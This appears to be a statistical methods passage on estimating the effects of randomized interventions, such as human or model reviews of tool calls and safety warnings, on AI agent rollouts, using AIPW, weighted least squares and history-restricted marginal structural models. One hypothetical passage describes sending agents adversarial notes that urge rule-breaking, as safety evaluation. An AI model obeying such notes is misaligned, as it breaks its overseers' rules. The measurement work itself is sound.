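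Wrong predictions don't bias the average. If $\hat\mu_1$ is 0.2 too high at some history, so is the predicted effect, but the correction for reviewed calls is 0.2 too low on average. Sawarni and colleagues show that this holds for any prediction rule that the analyst fits without using the rollout in question. If the analyst also had to estimate the assignment probabilities, either those estimates or the predictions would need to be right.

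Poor predictions do cost precision. With predictions of zero everywhere, AIPW turns into plain IPW and the four scores become 2, 0, −2 and 0. Their average is still 0.10, but with one decision point per rollout its standard error is 0.161, compared with 0.095 for the predictions of 0.7 and 0.6. An equivalent way of writing the score, which Qian uses, explains the difference:

$$\psi_t = \frac{(-1)^{1-A_t}}{P(A_t\mid H_t)}\Big\{Y - [1-e(H_t)]\,\hat\mu_1(H_t) - e(H_t)\,\hat\mu_0(H_t)\Big\}$$

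Here $P(A_t\mid H_t)$ is the probability of the assignment the call received. The formula uses the predictions only to compute a baseline, which it subtracts from the outcome. With a fair coin, this baseline is the average of the two predictions, 0.65 in the example. The model's predicted effect can therefore be far off without making the estimate worse, as long as that average is right.

The baseline helps most when it separates easy rollouts from hard ones. If half the rollouts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, a model that distinguishes the two groups lowers the variance of the scores from about 0.91 to 0.66. The experiment then needs about a quarter fewer rollouts for the same precision.

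### Cross-fitting

A flexible prediction model can memorise the outcomes in its training data. If it memorises every call's outcome under the assignment the call received, all the corrections are zero, and the estimate relies on the model's uncorrected predictions for the other assignment. Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each outcome with a model trained without that outcome.

Sawarni and colleagues divide the rollouts into five folds. They train a model on four folds, use it to predict the outcomes in the fifth, and repeat until every rollout has predictions. In the customer-support experiment they used boosted decision trees, which combine many small yes-or-no rules. The inputs included 41 features of the history, such as the proposed tools and the number of earlier errors.

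All decision points of a rollout have to be in the same fold because they share one final outcome and much of their history. If the third decision point were in the training data and the fourth were not, the model could match the fourth to the third by their shared history and reproduce the outcome. When the analyst computes standard errors across tasks, all rollouts of a task should also be in the same fold.

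Cross-fitting matters less for simple models, which can't memorise much. In Qian's simulations, which used smooth curves in two variables as predictions, estimates with and without cross-fitting did not differ substantially.

### Weighted and centred least squares

For proximal outcomes, mobile-health researchers usually fit a regression instead. In *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016), Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues proposed weighted and centred least squares, which ordinary regression software can run. *Personalizing digital mental health*, a trial of text messages to improve mood, used this method to analyse mood ratings three hours after each message.

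The analyst chooses a summary $S_t$ of the history with which the effect may vary, and models the effect as $f(S_t)'\beta$. If $f(S_t)$ is just the number 1, then $\beta$ is the average effect. The regression minimises

$$\sum W_t\Big[Y_t - r(H_t)'\alpha - \{A_t-\tilde p(S_t)\}\,f(S_t)'\beta\Big]^2$$

The features $r(H_t)$, such as the number of earlier errors, serve only to explain some of the variation in the outcome. The analyst also chooses $\tilde p(S_t)$, a reference probability that may depend on $S_t$ but on nothing else in the history. The weight is

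$$W_t = \frac{\tilde p(S_t)}{e(H_t)} \text{ if } A_t=1, \qquad W_t=\frac{1-\tilde p(S_t)}{1-e(H_t)} \text{ if } A_t=0$$

These weights make the data look as if the harness had used the reference probability everywhere. In the example with 100 refunds and 100 lookups, the harness reviewed 90 of the 200 calls, so 0.45 is a natural choice for the reference probability. The 80 reviewed refunds get a weight of 0.45 / 0.8 each, for a total of 45, and the 20 unreviewed refunds get 0.55 / 0.2 each, for a total of 55. The lookups have the same totals, so in the weighted data the type of call no longer predicts whether it was reviewed. If the experiment used the same probability at every decision point, all the weights equal 1.

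Centring means replacing the assignment $A_t$ with $A_t-\tilde p(S_t)$. Suppose half the calls are reads, which succeed 80% of the time, and half are writes, which succeed 50% of the time. A fair coin decides whether each call is reviewed, and reviews have no effect on either kind. An analyst estimates separate effects for reads and writes but omits the regression term for the lower success rate of writes. Without centring, the regression compares both reviewed reads and reviewed writes with the average unreviewed call, which succeeds 65% of the time. Reviews then seem to raise the success rate of reads by 15 percentage points and lower that of writes by 15.

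With centring, the assignment variable is +½ for a reviewed write and −½ for an unreviewed one. The two values are equally common among writes, so the variable averages zero among them and their lower success rate isn't mistaken for an effect of review. Both estimated effects are zero, as they should be. The same holds for every other feature of the history that the analyst leaves out or models with the wrong curve, because the centred assignment is unrelated to all of them in the weighted data. Centring therefore protects the estimates from errors in the model of the outcome, but not from errors in the model of the effect, $f(S_t)'\beta$.

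Boruvka and colleagues simulated 30 people with 30 treatment occasions each. The average effect was −0.20, but the effect differed between two states, and treatment was more likely in one of them. An ordinary regression for repeated measurements estimated −0.17 when the effect differed a little between the states and −0.10 when it differed a lot, and the share of 95% intervals containing the true value fell from 94% to 78%. The weighted and centred version estimated −0.20 in every case, with coverage of 95% or 96%. The ordinary regression was biased because it gave more weight to occasions on which the assignment probability was close to 1/2.

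Two attempts to gain precision can undo this protection. The first is to bring the weights closer to 1 by letting the reference probability depend on more of the history than $S_t$. In another simulation, this moved the estimate from −0.20 to −0.14. The second is to model how errors within a person correlate over time, which regression software allows. Boruvka and colleagues warn that this generally introduces bias, so the analyst should fit the model as if the errors were independent and account for the correlation in the standard errors.

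### Effects that vary with the history

If $f(S_t)$ contains the number 1 and an indicator for cancellations, the first component of $\beta$ is the effect of reviewing other calls, and the second is how much the effect of reviewing cancellations differs from it. An analyst can replace the indicator with the number of earlier errors or the position in the rollout. If the effect's true relationship with that variable is curved, the fitted line only approximates it. Sawarni and colleagues note that their version of this regression approximates the effect equally well at all decision points when the assignment probabilities are constant, but gives more influence to histories with probabilities near one half when they vary.

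Like the definition of a group, $S_t$ may use only information logged before the assignment. Boruvka and colleagues illustrate this with BASICS-Mobile, an app that sent college students either a mindfulness message or general health information after a short survey, then measured how much they smoked before the next survey. An analyst might ask whether the mindfulness message helps more when a student's need for self-control has just risen. $S_t$ may include this feature because it can be computed from the last two surveys before the message.

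"Whether the call returned an error" is not, because a review can change it. Suppose half of all writes are faulty and return an error unless a review replaces them. Tasks with a faulty write succeed 40% of the time, and other tasks succeed 80% of the time. Reviews replace half of the faulty writes with ones that return no error, but don't change whether any task succeeds. Among 100 unreviewed writes, the 50 without an error have a success rate of 80%. Among 100 reviewed writes, 75 have no error, but their success rate is only 67%, because 25 of them replaced faulty writes and their tasks still succeed only 40% of the time. At steps without an error, reviews would therefore appear to lower the success rate by 13 points, although they change no outcomes. An error at an earlier call doesn't cause this problem, because the review can't change it.

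Even a legitimate feature may not be the reason the effect varies. Reviews may help more with cancellations only because agents propose cancellations late in difficult tasks. The shop can still use the difference to decide which calls to review, but it can't expect reviews to work better if it makes the agent propose more cancellations.

### Final outcomes and the timing of an intervention

Qian's estimator for distal outcomes first uses a prediction model to compute $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ for each decision point, then uses regression to fit a simple formula, such as a constant or a straight line over time, to the AIPW scores. Analysts can weight the decision points equally or focus on particular ones. Because the prediction model needn't be correct, they can pool data from all decision points even if the relation between history and outcome changes over time. In simulations with a deliberately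 wrong prediction model, the bias stayed close to zero and the confidence intervals' coverage was close to the stated level with only 30 participants.

In HeartSteps, 37 sedentary adults received activity suggestions with probability 0.6 at up to five decision points a day. Qian estimated how each suggestion in the first five weeks affected the average daily step count in the sixth. On average over those five weeks, a suggestion added an estimated 69 steps a day (95% interval −107 to 245). When the effect was modeled as a straight line over time, it was 344 steps for the first suggestion (−74 to 761) and fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). With a more flexible curve, the estimated effect rose during the first week and crossed zero around the end of the second.

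Qian proposes that early suggestions build momentum, while later ones reach people who have formed the habit or stopped paying attention. But all three intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no decline, and 37 people are too few to tell whether there was one. Suggestions also continued during the sixth week, and stopping them might have changed the effect of the earlier ones.

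Unlike this trial, agent rollouts end at different times. An analyst who fits a line over decision points has to treat those after a rollout has ended as moments when no intervention was possible. Sawarni and colleagues average only the scores of the decision points that occurred, which instead gives the average per decision point.

### Events within the next few steps

A safety team may want to know whether a warning makes the agent less likely to break a rule at any time in the next few steps, assuming that no further warnings follow. In the experiment, however, further warnings can follow at random. Ordinary IPW uses only the windows without further warnings and weights each one by the product of the inverse probabilities of no warning at its later decision points. If a window contains two later decision points and a fair coin decides whether to warn at each, three quarters of the data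 get a weight of zero and the rest get a weight of 4.

*Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (Bao, Bell and colleagues, 2024) observes that much of this weighting is unnecessary, because once the agent has broken a rule, the outcome is "yes" whatever happens afterwards. Per-decision IPW therefore multiplies only the weights for decision points before the first violation.

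| After the decision point under study | Ordinary weight | Per-decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| No violation and no further warning | 4 | 4 |
| No violation, but a further warning | 0 | 0 |
| Violation before the next decision point | 4 without further warnings, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| No warning at the next decision point, then a violation before the last one | 4 without a warning at the last one, otherwise 0 | 2 |

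The two sets of weights have the same average. For example, after an immediate violation, the ordinary weight is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. Using 1 every time removes this variation.

In simulations where each later treatment had a probability of 0.2, the ordinary estimate had 1.08 times the variance of the per-decision estimate when the window spanned three decision points, and 1.45 times when it spanned ten. The per-decision estimate would therefore need 7% and 31% fewer participants, respectively, for the same precision. With three decision points, raising the treatment probability from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the variance ratio from 1.05 to 1.76.

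Bao and colleagues also reanalysed the trial of the alcohol app, in which 349 people received a notification with probability 0.6 each evening for 30 days. They asked whether a notification makes people more likely to open the app within 72 hours if no others follow. At least one other notification could be expected in 84% of these 72-hour windows. The per-decision estimate was an increase of 13.5% (interval about 8% to 20%), and ordinary weighting gave an increase of 8% (interval −3% to 21%).

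The method helps more when the event is common. People often opened the app, so many weights dropped out, but almost all of them remain when the event is a rule violation and the agent rarely breaks rules. For such an agent, the method is more useful for common events, such as "any successful write in the next five steps". It doesn't apply to outcomes that can change until the end of the rollout, such as the final state of a database. If the team only needs the effect of a warning while later warnings stay random, it doesn't need these extra weights.

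### Standard errors

The scores from one rollout share an outcome, so the analyst adds them up before measuring how much they vary. With $N$ decision points in the group and $n$ rollouts, rollout $i$ contributes

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in G}(\psi_{it}-\hat\tau), \qquad \text{and the standard error is}\quad \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^2}$$

Subtracting $\hat\tau$ from each score also accounts for the random number of decision points per rollout. Adding up the scores makes little difference if the tosses are independent and effects are small, but it can make a large difference when reviews strongly reinforce or replace one another, or when a harness fault links the tosses.

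If the conclusions are meant to cover new tasks, the sums should run over all rollouts of a task. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in the Presence of Cluster-Level Treatment Effect* (2021) addresses the same problem for weighted and centred least squares in trials with grouped participants, because earlier methods assumed that participants were independent.

With few rollouts or tasks, these standard errors tend to be too small, because fitting the model to the data makes its residuals on those data smaller than the true errors. For samples of up to 50 people, Boruvka and colleagues enlarge each person's residuals according to their leverage, which measures how strongly that person's data influence the fit. They also replace the usual critical value of 1.96 with one from a $t$ distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of people minus the number of coefficients.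 For a tool that appears in only five tasks, a regression with one effect and two control coefficients leaves two degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 4.30.

Sawarni and colleagues also use a $t$ distribution, but base its degrees of freedom on the total number of rollouts. In an experiment with thousands of rollouts, the critical value is then almost exactly 1.96 for every tool. But rollouts that never use a tool contribute nothing to its estimate, so a more cautious analyst would count only the rollouts, or tasks, in which the tool appears.

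### Many tools at once

An experiment on 33 tools yields 33 estimates, and analysts tend to focus on the largest. If reviews had no effect on any tool and each estimate had a standard error of 3 points, the largest of 33 independent estimates would still average about 6 points. Even when some effects are real, chance has usually inflated the largest estimate, so a new experiment will probably give a smaller estimate for that tool.

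Suppose the top tool has an estimated effect of 7 points, with an ordinary 95% interval from 1.1 to 12.9. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate among all 33 tools. This raises the critical value to 3.17 and widens the interval, which now runs from −2.5 to 16.5.

This correction is suitable when even one false claim would do serious harm, for example if the shop will stop reviewing every other tool. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a list of candidates to study further. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank $j$ with $0.05\,j/33$, finds the last rank that passes, and selects every tool up to that rank. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.018 and no later one passes, it selects two tools, while Bonferroni selects one. With independent tests, at most 5% of the selections are false on average.

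An analyst can also begin with a single test of whether any of the effects differs from zero. Boruvka and colleagues give such a test for several coefficients, and Lin and Qian for several versions of an intervention. If the test is positive, the analyst still doesn't know which effects differ from zero. Sawarni and colleagues report uncorrected intervals and propose testing the most promising tools in separate trials, with the comparisons fixed in advance. Estimates from new rollouts aren't inflated by the luck that helped a tool look promising, whereas widening the interval around the old estimate doesn't remove that inflation.

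### Checking the data

The estimates rely on the harness having tossed the coins as the log claims. To test this, the analyst compares the number of interventions with the sum of the logged probabilities. Among 4,000 decision points with fair coins, the expected number is 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 2,100 is more than three standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 600 experiments. When the probabilities vary, the analogous statistic is

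$$\frac{\sum(A_t-e(H_t))}{\sqrt{\sum e(H_t)\{1-e(H_t)\}}}$$

and it should behave like a standard normal variable. The analyst should also compute it for each tool and each position in the rollout, because a repeated random seed can leave the overall count looking perfect.

The next check compares decision points with and without the intervention on features from before the assignment, such as the number of earlier errors or the length of the conversation. The comparison needs the same weights as the estimate, since otherwise a higher review rate for refunds would look like a fault. With 41 features, about two will differ at the 5% level by chance. A large difference in one feature, or small differences in most features, suggests that the harness drew the assignment too early or that someone removed failed reviews from the data.

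A placebo outcome tests the whole calculation, including the weights, the folds and the standard errors. The analyst chooses something that was fixed before the assignment, such as whether the previous tool call returned an error, and estimates the intervention's "effect" on it, which is zero by construction. The prediction model's inputs must exclude this variable and any close copy of it. Otherwise the model can predict the placebo perfectly, and the estimate will be zero even if the weights are wrong.

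The analyst can also replace the real assignments with random draws from the logged probabilities and rerun the analysis on the real outcomes, several hundred times with a new draw each time. The fake assignments can't have affected the outcomes, so the estimates should centre on zero and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should contain zero. If only 85% do, the standard errors are too small.

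None of these checks detects problems that arise after assignment, such as missing outcomes. Sawarni and colleagues excluded 18 of 1,236 rollouts from their coding experiment because the final outcome was missing. To find out whether such exclusions distort an estimate, the analyst can estimate the intervention's effect on whether the outcome is missing. If there is an effect, the intervention influences which rollouts remain in the data.

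## Estimating the effect of a short sequence of interventions

Some of the shop's decisions involve more than one review. Two reviews in a row may help more or less than two with a gap between them. The benefit of a review may fade within a few steps or last until the end of the task, and a third hint may confuse an agent that two hints had already corrected. To study these effects, the analyst compares sequences of assignments, such as "review, review" with "review, no review".

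Single-step effects can mislead here, even if the analyst splits them by the previous assignment. Suppose an experiment sends an agent adversarial notes that encourage it to break a rule, and the rollout ends if the agent breaks it. In half of the tasks, each note has a 50% chance of succeeding. In the other half, notes never succeed. Without a note, the agent never breaks the rule. A first note raises the violation rate by 25 percentage points. Only a third of the rollouts that continue after it come from tasks where notes can succeed, so a second note has a single-step effect of 17 points. The second note seems less effective, although in any given task it works as well as the first. Comparing whole sequences avoids this problem because every sequence starts from the same mix of tasks. The violation rate is 0% with no notes, 25% with one and 37.5% with two.

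### Why models of the whole rollout break down

A simple marginal structural model (MSM) for a whole rollout with $T$ decision points gives each assignment its own effect on the mean outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,\ldots,a_T)] = \psi_0 + \psi_1a_1 + \cdots + \psi_Ta_T$$

where $Y(a_1,\ldots,a_T)$ is the outcome if the harness fixed all $T$ assignments in advance, and $\psi_t$ is what a review at decision point $t$ adds.

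To estimate the mean for one sequence without such a formula, the analyst needs rollouts that received exactly that sequence. If a fair coin flip decides each assignment, one rollout in 32 matches a given sequence of five assignments, and about one in a million matches a given sequence of 20. The inverse probability weights grow accordingly, from 32 to about a million.

The formula estimates 20 separate effects instead of a million means, so it doesn't need exact matches. If the assignment probability is the same everywhere, it doesn't need weights either. But it assumes that the effects are additive, and one of the things the shop wants to find out is whether they are.

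When the probabilities depend on the history, analysts must weight the rollouts again. Suppose the harness reviews with probability 0.8 after an error and 0.3 otherwise, and half of all steps follow an error, regardless of earlier assignments. Analysts usually multiply each factor of the weight by the overall probability of that assignment, here 0.55 for a review and 0.45 for none. These "stabilised" weights average 1 and vary less. But over 20 decision points they are still so uneven that 500 rollouts provide about as much information as one or two equally weighted rollouts.

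Long sequences may also be irrelevant to the question. *Causal inference in longitudinal studies with history-restricted marginal structural models* (Neugebauer, van der Laan and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of people who take or skip a headache drug every day for three months. An MSM for the last day's headache includes the effect of a tablet taken three months before, and few doctors care about that effect. Leaving the early tablets out of the MSM would mean assuming that they have no effect.

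### A window of k decision points

Neugebauer and colleagues instead restrict the question. A history-restricted marginal structural model (HR-MSM) sets only the last $k$ assignments before the outcome and leaves the earlier ones as they occurred:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(A_1,\ldots,A_{t-k},\,a_{t-k+1},\ldots,a_t)\mid V\,\right] = m(t,\mathbf{a},V;\beta)$$

The capital letters are the actual assignments in the experiment, and $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the $k$ assignments in the window. The analyst chooses the formula $m$, whose coefficients are $\beta$. $V$ contains any features of the history that the effect may vary with, all recorded before the window's first assignment, and it can be empty. The model allows earlier reviews to have strong effects, because it averages over those reviews instead of assuming they have no effect.

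With $k=1$, the difference between $a_t=1$ and $a_t=0$ is an ordinary excursion effect. A longer window gives one such effect for each pair of sequences. The outcome can also be measured after the window ends. For example, if the outcome is task success, the analyst can set the assignments at decision points 3 and 4 and leave all the later ones random.

The coefficients solve the weighted estimating equation

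$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=k}^{T_i}\; h\,M\;\frac{1}{\prod_{j=t-k+1}^{t}P(A_{ij}\mid H_{ij})}\;\Big\{Y_{it}-m(t,\mathbf{A}_{it},V_{it};\beta)\Big\}=0$$

The first sum runs over rollouts and the second over the windows within each rollout. With $k=2$, a rollout with 20 decision points has 19 overlapping windows, so every assignment except the first and last appears in two windows, once as the earlier assignment and once as the later.

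The expression in braces is the prediction error, which is the observed outcome minus the model's predicted mean for the assignments $\mathbf{A}_{it}$ made in the window. The fraction before it is the weight. The product in the weight covers only the $k$ assignments in the window, so with fair coins and $k=2$ every weight is 4, regardless of the rollout's length.

$M$ is the list of derivatives of $m$ with respect to each coefficient, so the equation becomes one equation per coefficient. For the formula $\beta_0+\beta_1a_{t-1}+\beta_2a_t$, the list is $(1, A_{t-1}, A_t)$. The weighted prediction errors must then sum to zero over all windows, over the windows with an earlier review, and over the windows with a later review. Adding the term $\beta_3a_{t-1}a_t$ gives four coefficients for four sequences, and the fitted mean for each sequence is then the weighted average outcome of the windows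 that received it.

The factor $h$ is a non-negative number that sets how much each kind of window counts in the fit. It may depend only on the step, the assignments in the window and $V$.

If the formula is linear, weighted least squares solves the equation. The sums assume that all planned steps occur. If reviews can end a rollout early, dropping the incomplete windows causes the same selection as in the adversarial notes example. The analyst has to treat the missing steps instead as moments when no review was possible.

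### An example with every step eligible

The score formula from the background section gives exact means for a two-step window. This time the harness tosses a fair coin at every step, not only when the agent proposes a database write. The agent still proposes a write with probability 0.8 after a reviewed step and 0.4 after an unreviewed one, so 60% of steps are writes. The mean score after assignments $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$ is

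$$0.25\times0.6 + 2a_{t-1} + 1.75\,(0.4+0.4a_{t-1}) + 0.5a_t = 0.85 + 2.7a_{t-1} + 0.5a_t$$

| Reviews in the window | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Earlier step only | 3.55 |
| Later step only | 1.35 |
| Both steps | 4.05 |

The single-step effects are 1.35 − 0.85 = 0.5 for the later review and 3.55 − 0.85 = 2.7 for the earlier one. In the background example, the earlier review had an effect of 2.8 when later reviews stayed random. The extra 0.1 arose because the earlier review led to more writes, and only writes could get a review. Here every step has the same chance of a review, so the effect doesn't include that 0.1.

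To see whether the effect fades, the analyst compares one recent review with one older review. Loewinger and colleagues call this contrast "effect dissipation". Here it is 1.35 − 3.55 = −2.2, so a review has a larger effect one step later than at its own step. A two-step window can't show what happens after that. With three steps, the mean is $0.8 + 0.1a_{t-2} + 2.7a_{t-1} + 0.5a_t$, so the effect rises from 0.5 at the review's own step to 2.7 one step later, then falls to 0.1 at the step after that.

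To estimate the dose response, Loewinger and colleagues average over the sequences with the same number of interventions. The means are 0.85 with no reviews, (3.55 + 1.35) / 2 = 2.45 with one, and 4.05 with two, so each review adds 1.6. Suppose instead that a second review in a row distracts the agent, which then loses 2 points at that step. The mean for two reviews falls to 2.05, below the 2.45 for one, so the second review does harm on average. This average hides the effect of timing, because two reviews are much worse than the earlier one alone (3.55) but better than the later one alone (1.35).

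Timing also complicates comparisons between spaced and consecutive reviews. Without the distraction, reviews at the last two steps of a three-step window give a mean of 4.0, while reviews at the first and third steps give 1.4. Only the consecutive pair includes the middle step, where a review has the largest effect on this outcome, so the gap isn't evidence for reviewing in a row. A fairer test compares each pair's effect with the sum of its two separate effects. The spaced pair adds 0.6 (0.1 + 0.5) and the consecutive pair adds 3.2 (2.7 + 0.5). Both equal their sums, so spacing makes no difference without the distraction. With the distraction, the spaced pair still adds 0.6, but the consecutive pair adds only 1.2, 2 points less than the sum.

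The earlier assignments also affect these figures. If the harness had reviewed steps before the window with probability $p$ instead of 1/2, all four means in the table would contain $0.8+0.1p$ in place of 0.85. The differences between them would stay the same, but only because reviews before the window don't change the effects of reviews inside it.

### Reading the model as a summary

Guo and colleagues point out that even a simple HR-MSM, with few coefficients, involves assumptions about every treatment sequence in the window, at every time and in every subgroup. They consider such a model highly unlikely to be correct unless the treatment has no effect.

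Loewinger and colleagues therefore don't assume that the formula is true. They define the coefficients as those that bring the formula as close as possible to the true means, by least squares with weights $h$. The estimates and confidence intervals are then valid for this best fit, whether or not the formula is true. If it is true, the best fit equals the true means, but the estimates are somewhat less precise than those from a method that relies on the formula.

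In the example with the distraction, the true means are 0.85, 3.55, 1.35 and 2.05. Suppose the analyst fits $\beta_0+\beta_1a_{t-1}+\beta_2a_t$, which has no term for consecutive reviews. If all four sequences are weighted equally, the coefficient for the later review is −0.5, which is the average of its effect when the previous step had no review (+0.5) and when it had one (−1.5). The formula also predicts 2.55 for two reviews, which is 0.5 too high.

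The result also depends on $h$. If $h$ weights the sequences by how often they would occur at a review rate of 10%, consecutive reviews count for less and the coefficient becomes +0.3. Analysts should therefore say which sequences such a coefficient averages over. Changing $h$ also helps check the formula. If the formula is correct, the coefficients should differ only by chance, so a clear change means that the formula has left something out.

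A summary such as the additive formula can be estimated more precisely than the difference between two particular sequences. With fair coins and a window of five, the estimated difference has about four times the standard error of a coefficient in the formula, because each sequence accounts for only one window in 32.

The analyst can also fit separate coefficients for each step of the rollout, or a single set for all steps. A single set gives more precise estimates, but it averages the effect of a pair of reviews at the start of a task with the effect of a pair just before the end. Letting the coefficients change smoothly with $t$ is a compromise.

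### Choosing the window length

Loewinger and colleagues recommend a window of two to five steps, which they found long enough to reveal many features of an effect and short enough for reasonable precision in small samples. The table shows the drawback of longer windows for 500 rollouts with 20 decision points each. The last column uses stabilised weights and is for the harness that reviews with probability 0.8 after an error and 0.3 otherwise.

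| Window length | Windows that match a given sequence, with fair coins | Factor by which uneven weights shrink the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2,375 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 250 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 19 |
| 20 | fewer than 1 | 370 |

Knowledge of the subject should also guide the choice of window. Neugebauer and colleagues studied ozone and children's hospital stays for asthma in 195 areas of Los Angeles over 72 quarters. They chose a window of four quarters because they expected most of the effect to occur within a year and families moved in and out of the areas. In an agent rollout, a hint may stay in the conversation until the end, while a corrected lookup may matter only until the agent uses the result.

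Using too long a window makes the estimate less precise. If the window is too short, the estimate still correctly answers a narrower question, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Staying correct with a short window is the main advantage over an MSM that omits early treatments, whose estimates can be wrong if those treatments matter.

A statistical test can help to set the length, but the choice of test depends on the design. Seya, Taguri and Ishii (2024), in *Estimation of time-varying treatment effects using marginal structural models dependent on partial treatment history*, want to estimate the effect of treating patients at every visit rather than never, and ask how many recent visits the model needs. Starting with one visit, they estimate the effect twice, once with weights for the whole history and once with weights for the window only. If the estimates clearly differ, they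 lengthen the window by one visit and try again. Under their assumptions, the expected difference is

$$\sum_{j>k}\psi_j\,q_j$$

where $\psi_j$ is the effect of treatment $j$ visits before the outcome. The factor $q_j$ measures how much more common that earlier treatment is among patients with treatment throughout the window than among those with none in it. Patients who take a drug this month usually took it last month, so $q_j$ is normally positive in medical records.

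If independent coin tosses decide the assignments, every $q_j$ is zero. The two estimates then agree however strong the earlier effects are, so the procedure will almost always stop at a window of one. The procedure also assumes that all the effects have the same sign, which excludes cases where early hints help and late hints distract. An agent experimenter can instead lengthen the window by one step and test whether the coefficients for the added assignment differ from zero.

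### Weights, correlation and predictions

The analyst can leave out the weights if the assignment probabilities depend only on the assignments in the window and on $V$. The simplest case is a fair coin flip at every step. An ordinary regression of the outcome on the last $k$ assignments then estimates the HR-MSM, with standard errors that allow for dependence within rollouts. In small-sample simulations by Loewinger and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time with the HC3 correction, which enlarges the residuals of the most influential subjects.

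Restricting the window usually makes the weights more even, but Seya and colleagues warn of an exception. Suppose a harness repeats its previous assignment with probability 0.9, regardless of what the agent does. In an MSM for the whole rollout, the stabilised weights are all 1, because each assignment's probability depends only on earlier assignments, and the weights' numerators condition on those too. An HR-MSM treats assignments before the window as confounders, so its numerators don't condition on them. With $k=1$, a repeated assignment gets the weight 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and a changed one gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Weights this uneven reduce precision as much as discarding almost two thirds of the data. The problem doesn't arise if the harness makes each assignment by an independent toss.

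As with single interventions, the analyst should fit the coefficients as if outcomes within a rollout were independent. Loewinger and colleagues give the same advice, but elsewhere in the paper they allow other correlation settings when the assignment probabilities don't depend on the subject's state. Even then, those settings can bias the estimate if an effect outlasts the window. In the example where a review adds 0.5 at its own step and 2.7 at the next, suppose each rollout has two scored steps, a fair coin decides whether each step gets a review, and the window is one step. If the analyst sets the correlation to $\rho$, the software uses the second step's prediction error when estimating the effect of the first step's review. That error contains the lasting effect of 2.7, so the estimate becomes $0.5-1.35\rho$. At $\rho=0.3$ this is about 0.1, a fifth of the true effect, while the independence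 setting gives 0.5.

Predictions can reduce the noise without biasing the estimates, as they do for single interventions. For a window of two, Loewinger and colleagues extend AIPW to the score

$$b_2+\frac{1\{A_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\}}{P(A_{t-1}\mid H_{t-1})}\,(b_1-b_2)+\frac{1\{A_{t-1}=a_{t-1},\,A_t=a_t\}}{P(A_{t-1}\mid H_{t-1})\,P(A_t\mid H_t)}\,(Y_t-b_1)$$

whose average estimates the mean outcome of the sequence $(a_{t-1},a_t)$. Here $1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the window received the stated assignments and 0 otherwise. The prediction $b_2$ uses only the history before the first assignment, while $b_1$ also uses what happened between the two. Each later term corrects the previous prediction in the windows that followed the sequence that far.

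In the four-sequence example, perfect predictions would lower the variance for "both steps" from 6.0 to 5.0 per window, so the experiment would need about 17% fewer windows. Most of the remaining variance is noise in the final score, which predictions from the history cannot remove. Loewinger and colleagues leave the version for longer windows to future work.

### Features measured inside the window

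The analyst may want to know whether two reviews help more in some situations than in others. The features in $V$ can describe the task, the proposal at the window's first decision point, or the number of reviews before the window. As with single interventions, $V$ must exclude anything the reviews could have changed, which in a window means everything after the first assignment.

The mistake is easy to make when the second call is the one of interest. In the four-sequence example, splitting the windows by whether the agent proposes a write at the later step lowers the earlier review's apparent effect from 2.7 to 2.0. The reason is the same as for the regression on both states in the background section.

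Loewinger and colleagues make an exception for features that the experiment randomises. Suppose the harness randomly picks one of two reviewing models for each review. The choice of reviewer is then part of the intervention, not a consequence of it, so the analyst can treat "no review", "review by the first model" and "review by the second model" as three possible assignments and compare sequences of them.

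### History-restricted and history-adjusted models

Researchers have used several names for these models, which Neugebauer and colleagues regard as essentially the same class. Guo and colleagues distinguish history-restricted models from history-adjusted ones. A history-restricted model uses one window length, fixed in advance, while a history-adjusted model describes the same outcome from many starting points at once, with a longer window for each earlier start. The original purpose of history-adjusted models was to help doctors update a treatment plan at every visit, using the patient's latest condition.

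Two parts of a history-adjusted model can give different values for the same quantity, as in the example with the distraction. From the earlier step, the analyst fits the additive formula to both assignments. From the later step, the analyst fits the effect of the last review separately for windows with and without a previous one. Both parts give the effect of a review at the later step when there was none at the earlier step. The first gives −0.5 and the second gives +0.5, and collecting more data will not remove the difference.

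According to Guo and colleagues, Robins and others proved in 2007 that this can happen when the models condition on the full history. A wrong model could give two estimates of the same mean that have opposite signs and are many standard errors apart, which would make the analysis useless for decisions. Guo and colleagues add that conditioning on only part of the history doesn't prevent the problem.

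If each part is read as a separate summary, the two disagree because they average over different things, but the shop still doesn't know whether to review the later step. Here the second part is right because it has a separate effect for each situation, but with longer histories the analyst can't fit every situation separately. Guo and colleagues show that such disagreements don't arise in models of blips on the ratio scale, because the blips at different times can take any values without contradicting one another.

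An analyst who fits several window lengths to the same data can check the fits against each other. With fair coins, the mean for "later step only" in a two-step window should equal the average of the means for the two three-step sequences that end the same way. In the example without the distraction, the three-step means are 1.3 and 1.4, which average to the 1.35 in the table. If the fitted formulas disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of them is too simple.

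### Use with AI agents

A search of preprints found no study that fitted an HR-MSM to AI agents. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effects of single interventions and of whole policies, but data from their experiments could also be used to estimate the effects of short sequences. If all 2,280 rollouts of one agent in the customer-support experiment reached a second decision point, each of the four possible sequences across the first two decision points would have about 570 rollouts. The difference in success rate between any two sequences would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and pooling over later positions would reduce it.

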